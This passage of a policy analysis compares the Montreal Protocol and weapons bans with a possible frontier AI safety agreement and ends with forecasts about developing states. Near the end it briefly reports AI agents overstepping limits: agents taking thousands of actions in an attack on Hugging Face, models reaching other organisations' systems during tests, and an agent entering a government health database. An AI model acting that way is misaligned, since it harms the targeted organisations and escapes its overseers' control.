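
The treaty in the bottom row concerns chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that screens out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed that industrialised countries would halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

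Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries received a concession and non-members faced trade restrictions. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year could delay each deadline by ten years and use more in the meantime. Members were to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect in 1989. They later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and began to refuse goods, such as refrigerators, that contained them. A non-member could escape these restrictions only by showing that it followed the rules anyway.

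India and China at first stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. Each used well under 50 grams of CFCs per person a year, while Americans used more than a kilogram. Both expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerator in the coming decades. Western companies were developing the substitutes and would own the patents. To India and China, the treaty looked like a request to pay foreign companies, after a ten-year grace period, to solve a problem that foreign companies had caused. Their absence could have undone the treaty, because their future demand might have cancelled out the cuts rich countries made.

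Members renegotiated the deal in London in June 1990. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* lists both countries among 42 non-members that attended. Under the new plan, as Dialogue Earth summarises it, developed countries would give up CFCs completely during the 1990s, developing countries would do so ten years later, and developed countries would pay into a Multilateral Fund to help with the cost of switching.

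The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays what negotiators called incremental costs. If a factory in Egypt needs new machines to make refrigerators without CFCs, the fund covers that extra expense but not the rest of the factory. Developed and developing countries hold equal numbers of seats on its executive committee, and neither side can outvote the other. In the amended treaty, rich governments also accepted that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on receiving money and technology. A developing country that did not get enough help could report this, and the other members would have to consider the matter before treating the country as a violator.

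Governments initially set the fund at $160 million over three years and promised more if China and India joined. By June 1991 the protocol had 71 members, including 13 developing countries that had joined since the London meeting, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. China announced at the June 1991 meeting that it would join, and members raised the fund to $200 million, as the British government told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). India joined in 1992.

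The Multilateral Fund was financing projects within months, according to its Secretariat, although developing countries' first target, a freeze on CFCs, was not due until 1999. Under resolution 1540, by contrast, the duties came before the funding. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 developing countries by June 2026. Rich countries had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025, and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion.

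The results are unusually good for an environmental treaty. Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The WMO reports that scientists in 2022 expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. Weather worsened ozone loss in 2026, but the long-term recovery remains on track, according to NOAA (2026).

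Members used the same method in 2016, when they agreed in Kigali to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs but turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) counts 175 ratifications. Rich countries had to start cutting in 2019 and most developing countries in 2024, but a second group of developing countries has until 2028, so the delay was no longer the same for the whole bloc.

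### Was the ozone problem just easy?

The Montreal Protocol may have succeeded because the problem was cheap to solve. Only about two dozen companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, the American firm DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. For some uses, including many sprays, the substitutes cost no more than CFCs. The Protocol's fund has paid out about $110 million a year on average since 1991, while rich countries promised developing ones $100 billion a year for climate change, about 900 times as much.

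Much of this is right, and it explains why the United States and its companies came to support the treaty. It does less to explain India and China, which were staying out while companies were already developing substitutes. The substitutes were also partly a result of the treaty, because companies had more reason to develop them once they knew the old products would become illegal. The Ozone Secretariat gives the sceptic's point some weight. It thinks the protocol's approach suited HFCs because substitutes existed for many uses, and it still lists medical inhalers and some aircraft fire extinguishers as difficult.

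The effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the trade measures because both arrived at about the same time. South Korea joined in 1992 and took no money from the fund, so fear of losing export markets probably mattered on its own. China also hoped to export refrigerators. But the trade measures were already in the 1987 text, and China and India did not join until they were promised money. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, credits the fund and the guidelines on technology transfer with the protocol's success, but doubts that other treaties can copy it. The promise of technology was weaker than the promise of money. Indian companies that wanted to make one of the substitutes complained that the Western owners of the technology asked too high a price.

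As a rough check, a model by Bernauer and colleagues predicts 145 ratifications of the ozone protocol by 2006, based only on its design (targets, monitoring, enforcement and aid for developing countries). The actual number was 164. The protocol was one of the 211 treaties they used to build the model, so the match is less impressive than it looks.

Even this treaty has had trouble with verification and funding. In 2018 scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities there acted. There is now a similar gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, another powerful greenhouse gas. When members met in Kigali in November 2026, they could not agree on how to run more monitoring stations in developing regions. Possible host countries worried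 about legal liability and control of their data, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

The same meeting set the fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 at $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The treaty's experts had estimated the need at $1.2 billion or more (Ozone Secretariat), and the previous budget was just under $1 billion, the largest ever, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. The Ozone Secretariat called the new sum adequate, but many delegates did not. If rich countries keep paying less, developing countries will have grounds to say that their own obligations depended on the money.

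### Landmines and nuclear weapons

Campaigners for the two weapons bans focused on what the weapons did to people. Arms control talks had usually been about how many weapons states needed to feel secure, which left the discussion to generals and to the countries that had the weapons. INEW's *Statement on Proposed Mine Ban Treaty Withdrawal from Humanitarian Disarmament Campaigns* traces the campaigners' approach, known as humanitarian disarmament, to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and defines it as reducing the human suffering and environmental harm that arms cause.

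Anti-personnel mines suited the humanitarian argument because they go on working after a war ends and can be set off by a child as easily as by a soldier. Civilians still made up 90% of recorded casualties in 2024, according to a researcher quoted by UN Peacekeeping. In the 1990s, surgeons and survivors made this case alongside a coalition of charities. The existing arms talks worked by consensus and produced only weak limits, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a total ban separately and sign it in Ottawa. The United States wanted an exception for Korea, did not get one, and stayed out.

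Delval and Rogers (2026), in *Legality and Reality*, count 122 signatures to the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997 and more than 165 parties by 2024. China, Russia, the United States, India and Pakistan have not joined. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, and those able to help the others must do so. Angola, Cambodia and Mozambique, whose wars had left them among the most heavily mined countries in the world, joined. They gave up a weapon that their own armies had used, and in return gained a claim to help with clearing it.

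The recent departures from the Mine Ban Treaty came from Europe. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, and the demining charity MAG expected Finland and Poland to follow on 10 January and 20 February 2026. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Mines cause as much suffering as they did when these countries joined, but the countries now fear Russia more, so the humanitarian case seems to have held only as long as governments felt fairly safe.

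Supporters of a nuclear ban copied the method. From 2013, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, hospitals and harvests, which led to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They must also help people harmed by nuclear explosions, which the older Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* explains that supporters see the treaty as closing a legal gap, since the older treaty does not expressly outlaw the weapons.

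Unlike the mine ban, the nuclear ban has so far required its members to give up little. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), the nuclear-armed states and the 33 states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons have all stayed out. Most members had already promised under the older treaty never to acquire the bomb. Support follows alliances closely. All 54 African states back the treaty, while 33 of the 47 European ones oppose it. But China, India, Pakistan and Argentina also oppose it, so developing states are not united even on this issue. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, depend on it for their defence and remain undecided.

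The first review conference of the nuclear weapons ban treaty adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus in New York on 4 December 2026. Members agreed on an international mechanism to help victims but did not settle its long-term funding, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Most of the richest countries are outside the treaty, so paying for this help falls largely to governments with little money.

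Members of the nuclear ban treaty still use the language of security. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that their declaration called nuclear weapons a threat "to the security of every state". The members reject the claim that the weapons protect anyone, so developing states can call them a threat without asking for action by the Security Council, whose permanent members own most of them.

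### Does the wording itself change anything?

Researchers cannot randomly assign governments to vote on a resolution about danger or one about development, so the closest substitute is to compare similar texts. For example, China's 2024 resolution on AI capacity won far more support than its 2021 resolution on technology controls. Because the two resolutions also asked for different things, the comparison cannot show that wording matters.

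Experiments can isolate the effect of wording on public support, though public opinion reaches UN delegations only indirectly. In *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support*, Dasandi, Graham and colleagues showed randomly varied messages about climate change to 7,500 adults in China, Germany, India, Britain and the United States. Messages about opportunities raised support for climate policies more than messages about threats did, and messages about health or the environment worked better than those about the economy or migration. Changemakr Asia's *Climate Health Risks Drive Stronger Public Support for Government Action* describes a trial of 16 messages in four countries, which also found that health appealed everywhere. The most effective details varied by country, and in South Africa they were children's health and water.

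In an American experiment, *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* (Gainous and Merry, 2022) compared three kinds of security message and found that messages about dependence on foreign energy worked best. *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) gave 1,850 Americans a warning about either the environment or national security, and the warning had more effect when it seemed to come from military or Republican leaders. At the UN, many governments likewise judged texts on export controls and cybercrime partly by whether China or Russia had sponsored them.

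All of these studies are about climate, and the two on security surveyed only Americans. A survey of seven large developing countries asked people what they would give up, which is closer to the choices treaties involve. Respondents agreed that climate change was urgent, but far fewer made it a priority once the questions named the trade-offs (*The public's views on climate policies in seven large global south countries*).

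## What does the record predict for a frontier AI safety agreement?

A frontier AI safety agreement would commit governments to test, limit, report on or oversee the most capable models to prevent severe harm. Governments have not started to negotiate one, but in the autumn of 2026 political leaders, company heads and scientists made several proposals for its contents. Most of these came from rich countries, so developing states will probably encounter the subject through texts that others drafted, as they did with export controls.

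### The proposals of late 2026

Finland and Norway published the first proposal on 21 September. The full text is in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross capability thresholds. They want all this done "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

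The leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. Five of those countries belong to the Group of 77: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the count at 21 countries a day later.

France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call, which companies signed alongside governments. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies. Of the governments, only Bahrain and Sierra Leone belong to the G77. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google, Meta and the Chinese developers are not on the list. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository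 of non-sensitive results. Developers promise mechanisms to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

The published versions differ on one important point, verification. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it among the urgent priorities, but the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks a means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). President Macron wants to enforce its principles by making agreement to them a condition of market access. By 23 November he counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories, according to the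 UN News report in allAfrica.

The United States and China made a much narrower arrangement during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, agreeing to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

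Three of the four briefers at the Security Council in September also made specific proposals, which Xinhua summarised. The table lists these proposals with the others. The fourth, Clément Delangue, focused on disclosure and open-source tools.

| Proposal | Main content | Developing states behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway | Testing before release; shared incident reports; possibly an international institution | 5 of 20 at launch |
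| Paris Call | Common evaluations; shutdown mechanisms; liability; incident reporting | 2 of 9 on the Dutch list |
| United States and China | Dialogue; channel for incidents | None, unless one counts China |
| Yoshua Bengio, scientist | Common definition of an incident; shared reporting; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design; licences for frontier AI | Addressed to the Council |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common ways to measure capabilities and risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities | Addressed to the Council |
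| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow bans that every country could support; systems to verify commitments; common tests; notice of serious incidents | Addressed to the Council |

Six of the G77's 134 members appear on the two declarations' published lists of signatories. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan do not. These absences are weak evidence of resistance, because both texts remained open for signature and the sponsors may have started with governments they knew. Kenya and South Africa signed a text that contemplates an international institution with a role in verification, which goes further than anything the G77 has said as a bloc.

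Guterres's call from Bridgetown in November covers similar ground, but it also includes help for countries to carry out the rules.

### Whose consent is needed

Nothing can limit frontier training unless the United States and China agree, because their companies build the most capable models. The American government showed in June that it can get a company to withdraw a finished model within a day. No other government has comparable power over Anthropic or OpenAI.

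Frontier AI companies depend on suppliers in a few other places. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. Taiwan has no seat at the UN and could not join an ordinary UN treaty, so a universal agreement might leave out one of the most important suppliers.

Some developing states matter because they host data centres. In May 2025 American and Emirati companies announced a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. Foreign companies could therefore train frontier models in the Emirates, which could give its government a way to resist a rule it disliked.

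Most other G77 members have no such leverage at the start, because Washington and Beijing could sign an agreement without them. The two governments would need those countries later to report incidents, police people who run downloaded models, and refuse to host companies that want to escape the rules.

### A small first agreement, or everyone

The main argument for starting with a few governments is speed. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and hope to have rules by 2028. A small group could agree faster, and its members could check each other more easily. The risk is also concentrated, since a rule covering a dozen companies would cover nearly all frontier training.

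The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is an encouraging precedent. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished it in Moscow that July in less than two weeks, then opened it to everyone. More than 100 countries signed within months, including India. Developing states had no part in the drafting, but they had complained for years about radioactive fallout, and the treaty mainly restrained the three countries that wrote it. France and China refused to sign, and both tested weapons in the atmosphere in the following years. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, also drafted largely by the Americans and Soviets, placed much heavier obligations on countries without the bomb, and India stayed out.

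A small group of states can write rules that developing states will accept, at least if the rules bind the group first. A US-China promise to test their own models for dangerous behaviour would resemble the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, while a promise to keep other countries from building such models would resemble the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Amodei's first idea, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, limits what the agreement covers but leaves membership open to all. Nearly every country has already renounced these weapons, and resolution 1540 requires governments to prohibit terrorists from making them. The ban would therefore be easy to join but would add little, unless it also required companies to show that their models refuse to help make such weapons.

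The first argument for wide membership is that anyone can download and run open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Users can remove the safeguards, a risk that the Paris Call's signatories acknowledge. Two governments could stop the next release, but they could not recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Companies could also move. Ships flying the flags of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands account for more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, largely because owners like the terms. A country that offered cheap power and no licensing office might similarly attract AI developers. This worry is easy to exaggerate at present, because a frontier training run needs a very large number of chips, and the likely members of a small agreement control who gets them.

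The worry grows with time, though. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that pace held for four years, a model that now needs 390,000 chips would need about 6,000 of the same kind, and many more countries could host the training. An agreement among a few countries might control the most advanced models for a while, but it could not control models of that capability for long.

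Shipping also suggests a remedy. Ports inspect foreign ships whatever flag they fly and can detain unsafe ones, so an owner cannot escape the rules just by registering in Liberia. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a similar system for AI. An international organisation would certify that countries regulate AI properly, and members would refuse AI-dependent goods from uncertified countries. Macron's market condition works on the same principle. Because it would not need every state's consent, many developing states would see it as another trade barrier.

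The other argument for wide membership is that governments work harder to carry out rules they helped write. Nearly all states have filed a first report under Security Council resolution 1540, but few keep their reports up to date. An AI agreement would depend more on willing cooperation, because a hospital in Accra or a bank in Lima might be the first to notice an AI agent behaving strangely.

Some researchers would change who is in the small group. Uppsala University (2026) says mid-sized economies must choose between depending on foreign frontier AI and falling behind, and proposes that they pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build their own. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) also argues for such "AI bridge powers" and reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes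 people who left home long ago and may not return. If such a partnership succeeded, any limit on training would need its consent as well as that of the United States and China, but the partnership would do little for Niger or Tuvalu.

The Group of 20 is a compromise between these sizes. Britain chairs it in 2027 and wants a single set of global principles and standards for AI, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. Its members include the United States, China and the G77 countries Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, but no small island states.

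### A licensing rule, first without a bargain

Suppose the United States, China and a few allies agree that nobody may start a training run above 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations without a licence. Each member's licensing office would apply the same safety tests, and members would not sell large quantities of AI chips to any country without such an office. They then ask the Security Council to make the rule binding on all states, as it did with resolution 1540.

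The threshold is easier to picture as hardware. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies bought from 2022 onwards, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> of the relevant operations per second, and a big run gets perhaps a third of that in practice. Reaching 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 90 days would take:

10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (10<sup>15</sup> × ⅓ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 390,000 chips

Hardly any company outside the United States and China could assemble that many, so the licence itself would cost most developing states nothing.

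Developing states would probably still object to a frontier AI safety agreement, but few would object to treating AI as a security threat, as Russia did almost alone in the Security Council in 2025. Nigeria might complain of paranoia. The objection to acting through the Security Council would be much stronger, because 178 countries would have no vote on a permanent rule, and Pakistan and India would repeat much of what they said in 2004.

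The objection to the remedy would be the hardest to answer. The companies already past the threshold would be American and Chinese, so Pakistan would repeat its warning about gatekeeping. The chip ban would also hurt countries that do not want to train a frontier model, because the chips that train models also run them. A ministry that wanted a few thousand chips for weather forecasts and hospital records could have its order refused because its government had no licensing office.

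### The same rule with four things added

Licensed companies would sell access to their models to customers in every member country on the same published terms. A government could suspend that access only for reasons listed in the agreement, and would have to explain its decision. The foreign customers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 overnight in June had no such guarantee.

Members would pay for regional testing institutes before any obligation took effect. Britain's AI Security Institute had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. A dozen institutes of that size would cost roughly a billion dollars a year, so the three-billion-dollar fund that Guterres has proposed would last about three years.

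If an AI agent did damage abroad, the victim could claim compensation from the government that licensed the developer, without having to prove carelessness. Under a 1972 convention, states are already liable in this way for any damage on the ground caused by objects they launch into space. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars and got three million. Tracing an AI agent will be harder than establishing who owned the satellite, so the agreement would also have to require companies to keep records that investigators could see.

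Developed and developing countries would hold equal numbers of seats on the board that sets the threshold and the tests, and neither group could outvote the other. The Montreal Protocol's fund has used this arrangement for three decades. Members would adopt the rule as a treaty, without involving the Security Council.

| Objection | Bare rule | Rule with the four additions |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Weak | Weak |
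| Forum | Strong: the Council would legislate for everyone | Mostly met, except for states that want a veto of their own |
| Remedy | Strong: refused chips, and a gap fixed in law | Much weaker for users of AI; still strong for states that want to build frontier models |

Barbados would get most of what Prime Minister Mottley asked for at Bridgetown, except a switch of her own. Pakistan would get the voice it wanted, though it might still call the threshold gatekeeping. India is the difficult case because it wants to develop its own models, and guaranteed access to American ones does not replace that. It has also preferred consensus to votes, as it did on climate.

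Each addition that made the agreement more attractive to Kenya would give the United States another reason to stay out. American companies would bear most of the liability, and a board on which other members could block the United States would decide how much computing power those companies may use. China might accept a board more easily, but it would also have to accept claims against its own companies.

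The ozone treaty's ten-year delay for developing countries would not work as a concession in a frontier AI agreement. The delay did little harm because each factory added only a little to the damage. With AI, a single exempt training run could produce the model that the treaty was meant to prevent. Negotiators could safely exempt only countries that were unable to carry out such a run, so the exemption would be of little use to them.

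### What sharing the benefits would risk

Research on AI benefit-sharing is limited and mostly describes options, since nobody has tried it on a large scale. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing resources such as computing power, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the money AI earns. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, spread its benefits widely and act together to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

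The options carry different risks of spreading dangerous abilities.

| What a country receives | Proliferation risk | What it can do if relations sour |
|---|---|---|
| Money, such as a share of AI profits | Very low | Keep what it already has |
| Use of a model over the internet | Low to moderate: the developer can watch and refuse, but users can misuse answers or train a rival model on them | Little: the supplier can cut it off |
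| Chips | Moderate: the same chips can train models | Keep the chips until they wear out or become obsolete |
| The model's weights | High: the recipient can remove safeguards and copy them | Keep the model permanently |

Except for money, the forms of sharing that are safest for the supplier tend to leave the recipient more dependent. Developing states ask most often for technology transfer and affordable access, so the two sides are likely to disagree about which form to choose. A company that had promised cheap access might also have to refuse a laboratory's request on biosafety grounds, which would repeat the argument about fermenters.

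The best evidence on whether such sharing backfires comes from nuclear trade, and researchers disagree about what it shows. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced a military threat. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. Miller argues that these programmes add technical ability but also make secret work easier to detect and sanctions more painful, because the country could lose its supply of fuel and parts.

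Miller's argument supports sharing AI over the internet more than it supports sharing weights. A country whose hospitals and tax office ran on a foreign model would have a lot to lose by breaking the agreement. Diplomats from developing states would see this as leverage over them, so the terms for cutting off access matter as much as the price.

### Five predictions

The percentages are rough judgements, because there are too few past cases to calculate them.

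1. **Developing states will argue about terms and seldom deny the danger.** If the G77 makes a joint statement at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, it will ask for access and capacity-building and will not dispute that frontier models carry serious risks. The ground is three years of statements in which G77 members mostly accepted the risk. Confidence: 90%.
2. **The first binding multilateral agreement to limit or license frontier training will start small.** If one takes effect by the end of 2032, it will do so with fewer than 40 members, and G77 members will make up less than half of them. The lists of signatories from September and November point that way, and so does the slow pace of universal talks. A treaty negotiated through the General Assembly would probably prove this wrong. Confidence: 75%.
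3. **Money that arrives early will widen the membership.** An agreement that pays developing countries before their duties begin will have more than half of the G77 within five years, and one that offers no money will not. The ozone treaty is the main ground. But many developing states joined the mine ban on much looser promises of help, and a licensing rule would cost most of them little. Confidence: 60%.
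4. **India will not join such an agreement as an ordinary member in its first two years.** It stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, resisted new climate duties even in the General Assembly, and now claims a right to develop its own models. It later joined three export-control clubs that it had once criticised, so an invitation to be a founder could change its answer. Confidence: 75%.
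5. **The United States will not let an international body refuse permission to an American developer before January 2029**, when the present administration's term ends. The ground is what American officials have said in public since 2025. Confidence: 95%.

### Reasons to doubt the record

AI may be too unlike the earlier technologies for the record to be a good guide. Germ samples, fermenters and reactors are physical things, whereas a model's weights are a file. AI also changes much faster than treaties do. India and China joined the ozone treaty about four years after its adoption, and in four years the computing needed for a given AI model might fall by a factor of 64. This objection weakens the third prediction most, since the money might arrive after the threshold had become obsolete. It weakens the first and fourth less, because they depend on how governments behave when others write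 the rules.

Companies also hold this technology, and governments do not fully understand it. At Paris the companies signed beside the heads of government, which has no real parallel in the nuclear talks. But governments did regulate the two dozen companies that made most of the world's CFCs, and Anthropic obeyed the American order in June. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio rejected the idea that the companies are trapped in a race, telling the Council that "they would slow down if they could. They can". The harder problem for developing states is that only a company's home government can compel it, and these companies are based elsewhere.

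Incidents that cross borders could quickly change states' positions. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions over five days during the July attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems during tests. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. In an essay published in Puel's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave the July incidents as his reason for calling the Council meeting.

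The publicly known victims were mostly companies and institutions in rich countries. If an AI agent shut down a central bank in Africa, the African Group might ask for emergency action within days, as Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone did over Ebola. They would probably want help and compensation more than a cap on training. The first prediction would still hold after such an incident, but the second might not, because a shock can bring many governments into an agreement at once.

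The most serious objection is that developing states' views may hardly matter. In 2025, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* judged that American opposition was the main reason the appeal would not lead to concrete rules. At the Council in September 2026, Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Most frontier developers are American, so a treaty that satisfied every member of the G77 but left out the United States would not cover most frontier models.

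The United States is open to some kinds of agreement, however. It set up an incident channel with China two days after Kratsios spoke. The channel places no obligations on other countries, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) treats it mainly as a way for the two powers to get into the habit of talking. Washington seems willing to deal with an equal but not to submit to a body in which other countries have votes, which is what developing states want most.

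The consent of developing states would matter more if the United States reversed the change in position it made between December 2024 and September 2025, or if other governments went ahead without it and made compliance a condition of market access. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria together have more than two billion people, and any AI company would find it expensive to ignore a condition of sale that they shared with Europe. However, the July attack began in an internal test, before any sale. Buyers can demand promises about internal testing, as the Paris Call's signatories did, but without inspectors inside an American laboratory they would have to trust the company to keep its promises.
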